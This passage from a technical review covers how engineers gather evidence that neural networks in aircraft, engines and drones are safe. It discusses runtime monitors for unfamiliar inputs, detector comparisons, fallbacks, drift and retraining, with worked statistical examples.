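| Is the trained network stable? | Suitable | Suitable | Possible, with limited confidence |
| Does repeated training give similar networks? | Suitable | Not suitable | Not suitable |
| How does it behave in rare combinations of conditions? | Suitable | Possible together with statistics | Possible for specific catastrophic scenarios |
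| Can the system reach a dangerous state? | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Does the method scale to large networks? | Yes, by sampling | Yes, but only locally | Requires people |

They describe these ratings as an initial assessment. The entry on rare combinations seems generous to statistical tests, which find a rare problem only if the data include the conditions that cause it. Their main recommendation is to combine methods, because most proofs cover only small regions and tests cover only individual points.

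They also found a gap between technical metrics and what the finished system needs. A developer may be pleased with 95% accuracy, but a safety engineer wants to know where the errors in the other 5% occur and whether the rest of the system can handle them. A 2024 NASA report on assuring learned components in aircraft lists the kinds of evidence needed but describes some of its suggestions as preliminary, so it was unsettled in both Europe and the United States how much evidence is sufficient.

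### How much the published cases can show

Case reports can show that a method works in practice, but not how often it fails. Companies decide whether to take part in a project such as ForMuLA and which network to bring. If ten companies tried a method and only the two successful ones published their results, readers would see a success rate of 100% when the true rate was 20%. Commercial interests also matter. Cofer lists positioning Collins as a technology leader in the field among ForMuLA's goals.

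ForMuLA used a trained network and real bearing data, but for maintenance on the ground. The runway-alignment system would influence pilots during landing, but Dalla Corte presents it as a hypothetical example. Neither published case follows a network through years of operation, so they don't show whether the test results predicted the errors in service.

For many industrial networks, outsiders have only the developer's claims about accuracy. Chouhan and colleagues, for example, report that their virtual sensors for a 125 cc engine are accurate across the operating space. To use such a claim in a safety argument, an assessor would need the errors at individual operating points, the accuracy of the reference sensors and the rule for separating test data from training data. Ideally, an independent team would also repeat some of the measurements on another engine.

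The bearing estimator is easier to check than most. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) provides trained models, test data, example properties and the procedures for generating them. Other researchers can run their own proof tools on the same networks and would probably find any mistake in the original proofs. They cannot tell from these files whether the bearings in the data wear the same way as those in a particular airline's fleet.

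## Evidence from operation: noticing when the network leaves tested ground

If an airline's bearings wear in a way that the test data did not include, a network that estimates their remaining life will still output a number of hours, and that number will look no different from a reliable one. Engineers can therefore choose to trust the network only in conditions like those they tested. A *runtime monitor*, a program that runs alongside the network, checks during operation whether the current conditions are similar enough. If they are not, the system switches to a *fallback*, such as a simpler model, a lower power limit or a human operator.

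### How a monitor changes the safety claim

A system with a monitor can still fail in two ways. The network can exceed its tolerance without triggering an alarm, or the monitor can raise an alarm and the fallback can fail:

P(failure) ≤ P(exceedance without alarm) + P(alarm and fallback fails).

Suppose a torque network exceeds its tolerance in every cold start at altitude and nowhere else. These starts make up 0.2% of use, and a monitor flags 90% of them, so undetected errors remain in 0.02% of use. If the monitor raises an alarm in 1% of all use, including false alarms, and the fallback fails in 1% of those cases, this adds failures in another 0.01% of use. The total failure rate falls from 0.2% to 0.03%.

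Testers can apply the zero-failure bound to the network and the monitor together. A test then fails only if the network exceeds its tolerance and the monitor raises no alarm. After 2,995 tests without a failure, they can claim with 95% confidence that such failures occur in fewer than one case in a thousand. A monitor that always raises an alarm would also pass every test, so testers have to measure false alarms too. The claim holds only for the operational profile that supplied the tests, but a monitor is mainly meant to catch conditions outside that profile.

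*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) distinguishes monitors that check whether the system is inside its operating domain, monitors that look for inputs that differ from the training data, and monitors that look for signs that the output is wrong. It combines all three kinds for a network that finds the runway in camera images. The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude, so it cannot detect fog. A separate monitor therefore compares each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. If each of these four checks independently rejected 1% of normal images, together they would reject about 4%.

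Only 64% of the 12,212 training images lay inside the domain that Dario and colleagues had specified, and they removed the rest. Otherwise a monitor that learns from the training data would not have flagged conditions outside the domain. Such a monitor can also miss untested conditions. If a torque network was trained on 500 cold starts but tested on none, the monitor raises no alarm in a cold start. Engineers who want to trust the network only where it was tested have to compare new inputs with the test points as well.

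### Five monitors and their formulas

A *range check* raises an alarm if any input lies outside its recorded limits:

xᵢ < aᵢ or xᵢ > bᵢ for at least one input i.

It is quick and easy to verify, but it ignores relations between the inputs. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes linear relations into account:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here μ contains the average of each input in the recorded data, and K is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each input varies and how strongly the inputs vary together.

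Suppose two pressure sensors in a fuel tank both average 5 kPa with a standard deviation of 2 kPa, and their recorded readings run from 1 to 9 kPa. Because both rise with the fuel level, their correlation is 0.95.

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Range check | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kPa | 8 kPa | Passes | 1.5 |
| 8 kPa | 2 kPa | Passes | 9.5 |
| 9.5 kPa | 9.5 kPa | Alarm | 2.3 |

The readings of 8 and 2 kPa are each common separately, but the recorded data contain no similar pair. A faulty sensor could produce such a pair.

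The engineer also has to choose an alarm threshold. For two normally distributed inputs, D exceeds a threshold d with probability e^(−d²/2). At 100 readings per second, a threshold of 3.7 would give about six false alarms per minute, and 6.3 would give about one per 1,000 hours. Real data rarely follow a normal distribution that far from the average, so the engineer should check the threshold on long recordings.

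The Mahalanobis distance can fail when the relation between inputs is curved. For example, the position and velocity of a vibrating part, suitably scaled, lie on a circle. The centre of the circle is far from all the data, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0, lower than the √2 of every recorded point. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2025), in *phepy*, propose simple test cases like this to check whether a detector recognises linear relations, curved relations and thin regions of data in a high-dimensional space.

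An *autoencoder* can learn curved relations. It is a network that compresses the inputs into fewer numbers and then reconstructs them. The monitor raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is too large:

‖x − g(h(x))‖ > c,

where h compresses, g reconstructs and c is the threshold. For the two pressure sensors, h could be the average and g could use that average for both readings. The readings 8 and 2 become 5 and 5, an error of 4.2 kPa. But readings of 20 and 20 have no reconstruction error at all, so the system still needs the range check.

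*LSTM VS. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors. This method missed a handful of the thousands of fault samples and flagged about 5% of the normal ones, often on days when the pump ran in conditions rare in the training data. About 93% of its alarms were correct, which implies that roughly 40% of the test samples were faulty. With the same error rates, only about 2% of alarms would be correct for a pump that is faulty 0.1% of the time.

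An *ensemble* consists of several networks trained on the same task from different starting weights. The monitor calculates how much their outputs f₁ to f_M differ from their average f̄:

s = √(Σ (fₘ − f̄)² / (M − 1)).

If three torque networks output 150, 152 and 151 Nm, the standard deviation s is 1 Nm. If they output 150, 175 and 128 Nm, s is about 24 Nm, probably because the training data do not determine the answer at that point. However, networks trained on the same data can all output nearly the same wrong value.

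The monitor can also compare the network with a *simple physical model*. For a four-stroke engine, such a model could be

p = η m H / (4π),

where m is the mass of fuel burned per working cycle, H is its energy content and η is the engine's efficiency. With 125 milligrams of fuel, 43 megajoules per kilogram and an efficiency of 35%, p is about 150 Nm. If the physical model is never wrong by more than b, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever |f(x) − p| > c, then every output without an alarm satisfies

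|f(x) − y| ≤ b + c.

This bound also holds at untested points. With b = 6 Nm and c = 4 Nm, it guarantees a tolerance of 10 Nm. But then the physical model meets the tolerance on its own, so the safety argument depends on that model, and the network only adds accuracy in normal operation. Establishing b can also be hard. If the efficiency falls from 35% to 33%, the formula's result is off by almost 9 Nm.

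For a learned dynamic model, these checks should cover a window of recent values, because a sequence of ordinary pedal positions can still put the engine in an untested state. The monitor can also use the network's neurons. Cheng and colleagues record which neurons switch on for the training data and warn if a new input produces a pattern that isn't similar to any of those recorded. Like neuron coverage, this method can't reveal a resonance that the torque network never learned.

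### A drone controller with three self-checks

In *Self-Protected Virtual Sensor Network for Microcontroller Fault Detection*, Sternharz, Skackauskas and colleagues (2022) tried a range check, the Mahalanobis distance and an autoencoder on data from a real drone. The drone's controller converts pitch, roll and throttle signals into commands for two control flaps and a motor. The team trained a recurrent network to estimate what a healthy controller would do, using five minutes of data from an intact one. On another 30 seconds of data, the root mean square error was below 0.04 of the data range.

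They then made a 30-second recording of a controller running malicious software. The differences between its commands and the network's outputs revealed the faults. The self-checks correctly gave no warning, because the inputs were familiar and the fault was in the controller.

Next, they trained a deliberately poor network on only five seconds of data. Its mean squared error rose from 1.2 to 97.8, and its output differed from the controller's in places where the network was wrong. At one such point, the input was outside the recorded range and the Mahalanobis distance was at its highest, so an operator would know not to trust the comparison. Finally, they added a constant offset to the input signals partway through a recording. The autoencoder detected the start of the offset and most of the affected samples, and the range check also raised an alarm.

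The experiment shows that the checks can separate a network's errors from a device's faults, but Sternharz and colleagues present the results mainly as plots and give no rates of missed detections or false alarms. The error below 0.04 was measured on data that cover only about a third of the throttle range used in training. The task was also easy, because the controller follows simple linear rules. For example, the command for the right flap is half the difference between the pitch and roll signals. The team also points out that if the reference controller is faulty, both the network and its checks will learn the fault as normal behaviour.

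### PAGER

*PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy et al., 2023) argues that disagreement alone is not enough to predict a regression network's errors. In one of its examples, the true function drops suddenly by 20 in a region without training data. The network continues the smooth curve from the neighbouring data, so its error is large even though its uncertainty is low.

Their method gives the network F a training point r, called the anchor, and the difference x − r instead of the input x. The program calculates the output for the same x with several anchors and measures the spread of the results. This works like an ensemble but needs only one network.

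The program then swaps the roles. It uses the new point x as the anchor and predicts the outputs at training points, where the correct values are known:

score(x) = max |y_r − F(x, r − x)|, over a sample of training points r.

A large score means that x does not fit the relation in the training data. PAGER divides both measures into a lowest quarter, a middle half and a highest quarter, and combines them:

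| Spread across anchors | Low or middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Familiar | Low risk |
| Middle | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

Thiagarajan and colleagues compared PAGER with DEUP, which trains a second model to predict the first model's errors, and DataSUITE, which identifies inputs inconsistent with the training data. They excluded a range of output values from the training data. "Missed" is the share of samples rated familiar or low-risk whose error was among the largest 20%. "False alarms" is the share of samples rated moderate or high-risk whose error was among the smallest 20%. Rating samples at random would give about 20% for both.

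| Data (number of inputs) | Missed: DEUP / DataSUITE / PAGER | False alarms: DEUP / DataSUITE / PAGER |
|---|---|---|
| Levy test function (2) | 9.3% / 19.7% / 10.9% | 10.0% / 15.3% / 5.0% |
| Airfoil (5) | 8.8% / 6.0% / 0.8% | 6.2% / 6.4% / 3.6% |
| Robot arm (8) | 17.6% / 18.4% / 6.4% | 18.7% / 10.7% / 12.0% |
| F-16 ailerons (39) | 14.4% / 11.2% / 0.9% | 16.0% / 8.0% / 4.1% |
| Drug and target molecules (32,000) | 16.5% / 29.2% / 9.3% | 19.7% / 30.9% / 9.9% |

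PAGER missed fewer errors than both alternatives on eight of the nine data sets in this comparison. The team claims that PAGER reduces both kinds of mistake by more than 50%, but it halved the missed errors on only four of the nine data sets when compared with the better alternative.

Dalla Corte discusses PAGER as a possible future addition to his safety process for aircraft. PAGER would need changes first, because it ranks the samples in a batch against each other and so always rates at least a quarter of them as moderate or high-risk, even if every error is tiny. In a car, it would have to rate each output as it arrives, so engineers would need fixed thresholds linked to the tolerance. They would then have to measure again how many exceedances the method misses.

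### Fifteen detectors close to chance

The largest recent comparison on regression tasks gave discouraging results. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested 15 novelty detectors on networks that predict five material properties, such as stiffness and refractive index. They trained each network on one group of materials, for example those without oxygen, and checked whether the detectors could recognise the other group from the network's internal values. They did this for 264 combinations of task, network and group.

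The AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random novel sample a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best detector's AUROC averaged 0.531. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) reports better values, from 0.67 to 0.69, for a nearest-neighbour detector on three other regression data sets.

These numbers imply missed-detection rates if the scores of familiar and novel samples follow normal distributions with equal spread. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.531 misses about 94% of novel samples, and one with an AUROC of 0.68 misses about 84%. To catch 95% of novel samples, the better detector would also have to flag 84% of familiar ones.

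According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is under novel and under familiar conditions. Engineers can't calculate it because they don't know how probable each input is under conditions they have never seen.

For three of the five materials tasks, even classifiers trained on labelled examples of both groups could not use the networks' internal values to tell the groups apart. The networks had discarded the distinguishing information because their predictions did not depend on it. A monitor for the torque estimator should therefore check the four inputs directly, which is also easier. Yu and colleagues did not test ensembles or detectors that work on the inputs, so such monitors might do better.

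### When an alarm is useful

The novelty of an input does not reliably indicate the size of the network's error. In 111 of the 264 combinations in *MOOD*, the network's average error was no larger on the novel materials than on the familiar ones, so an alarm there would switch off a network that was working well. A torque network can also be wrong at a familiar operating point because the fuel has changed, and no check on its four inputs can detect this. When Yu and colleagues discarded the predictions that the detectors flagged first, the improvement over discarding predictions at random was at most 37% of what perfect knowledge of the errors would have given.

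A monitor therefore needs its own tests. Engineers can leave all cold starts at altitude out of the data they use to build it, then check whether it flags them. If they test it on 59 independent cold starts at altitude and it flags all 59, they can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of such starts. This result applies only to cold starts at altitude. Engineers can repeat the test with other conditions, but they can't draw a representative sample of conditions that nobody has thought of.

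The fallback also has to work in the conditions that trigger the alarm. A simpler torque model calibrated on a warm engine is a poor fallback for cold starts. A Safety Net uses a stored table of correct answers wherever the network is known to be wrong, but most measured systems have no such table. Sternharz and colleagues note that a monitor used in operation needs fail-safe logic designed for the application, which their experiment did not include.

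A warning can leave very little time to act. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor designed to warn 0.25 seconds before an aircraft leaves its safe limits. An automatic system may be able to act in that time, but a pilot probably can't. Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged samples in a row, but this leaves less time to respond. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to detect, but the detector that was best at finding changes in the lander's dynamics involved a similar trade-off with delay.

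### Service hours, drift and retraining

A network in service can accumulate far more operating hours than any test bench. If 10,000 cars each drive 300 hours in a year without a dangerous failure, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per million hours. The calculation assumes that the network and its operational profile stayed the same. If the manufacturer installs a retrained network after nine months, only the last 750,000 hours count for the retrained network, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to four per million hours.

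Someone also has to notice the failures. If the network has replaced the torque sensor, the car has no measured torque to compare with the network's estimate, and most exceedances will leave no trace. The manufacturer could keep the sensor in 20 cars, but their combined 6,000 hours a year would support a limit of only one exceedance in 2,000 hours. The monitor's alarm log can still help by showing which untested conditions drivers meet and where to run the next bench tests.

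*Drift* means that conditions change over time. If only the operational profile changes, much of the original evidence still applies, because engineers can weight each group's exceedance rate by its new share of use. They can do this only for conditions that the tests covered.

Ageing is harder to deal with because it changes the correct output. Suppose the network's error was at most 6 Nm in the tests, and wear reduces the engine's torque by 1 Nm every 20,000 kilometres. After 80,000 kilometres, the error may reach 10 Nm, but the inputs look the same as before, so range checks, the Mahalanobis distance, autoencoders and ensembles give no warning. The simple physical model doesn't help either if it still uses the efficiency of a new engine. The manufacturer has to measure older engines again, or include them in the original tests and limit the approval to the mileage they cover.

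The Mahalanobis distance also grows when one of the two fuel pressure sensors slowly drifts upwards with age, because its readings stop matching the other's. Engineers should not let the monitor update its averages automatically from recent data, because it would gradually come to treat the drift as normal.

Retraining can correct for ageing, but the old network's test results don't apply to the new one, so the developer has to rerun the tests and set the monitor's thresholds again. The developer can reuse the test plan, and also the test data if they have been kept out of training and their reference values still describe the engine. A proof that the two networks' outputs stay close in some region can extend the old error bound to the new network there, as it does after rounding the weights, but only if the engine has not changed.

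The new training data can also weaken the monitor. If the developer adds recordings from severe cold and rebuilds the monitor from them, the monitor stops raising alarms there, even if nobody has tested the new network in those conditions. If the developer uses the fallback's outputs as reference values, the network learns the fallback's errors.

This problem is most extreme for a network that keeps learning during operation. In the 2000s, NASA flew such networks on a modified F-15 fighter in its Intelligent Flight Control System project. The networks adjusted their weights in flight to help the pilot keep control after simulated failures, such as a jammed control surface. Ground tests could not cover the weights the networks would have minutes later, so NASA developed a monitor that estimated the uncertainty of the network's output during the flight. The test pilot could also switch back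 to the proven conventional control system, which made this a reasonable way to try out the technique. However, a short flight programme provides little statistical evidence. Even 100 hours without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about three per 100 hours.
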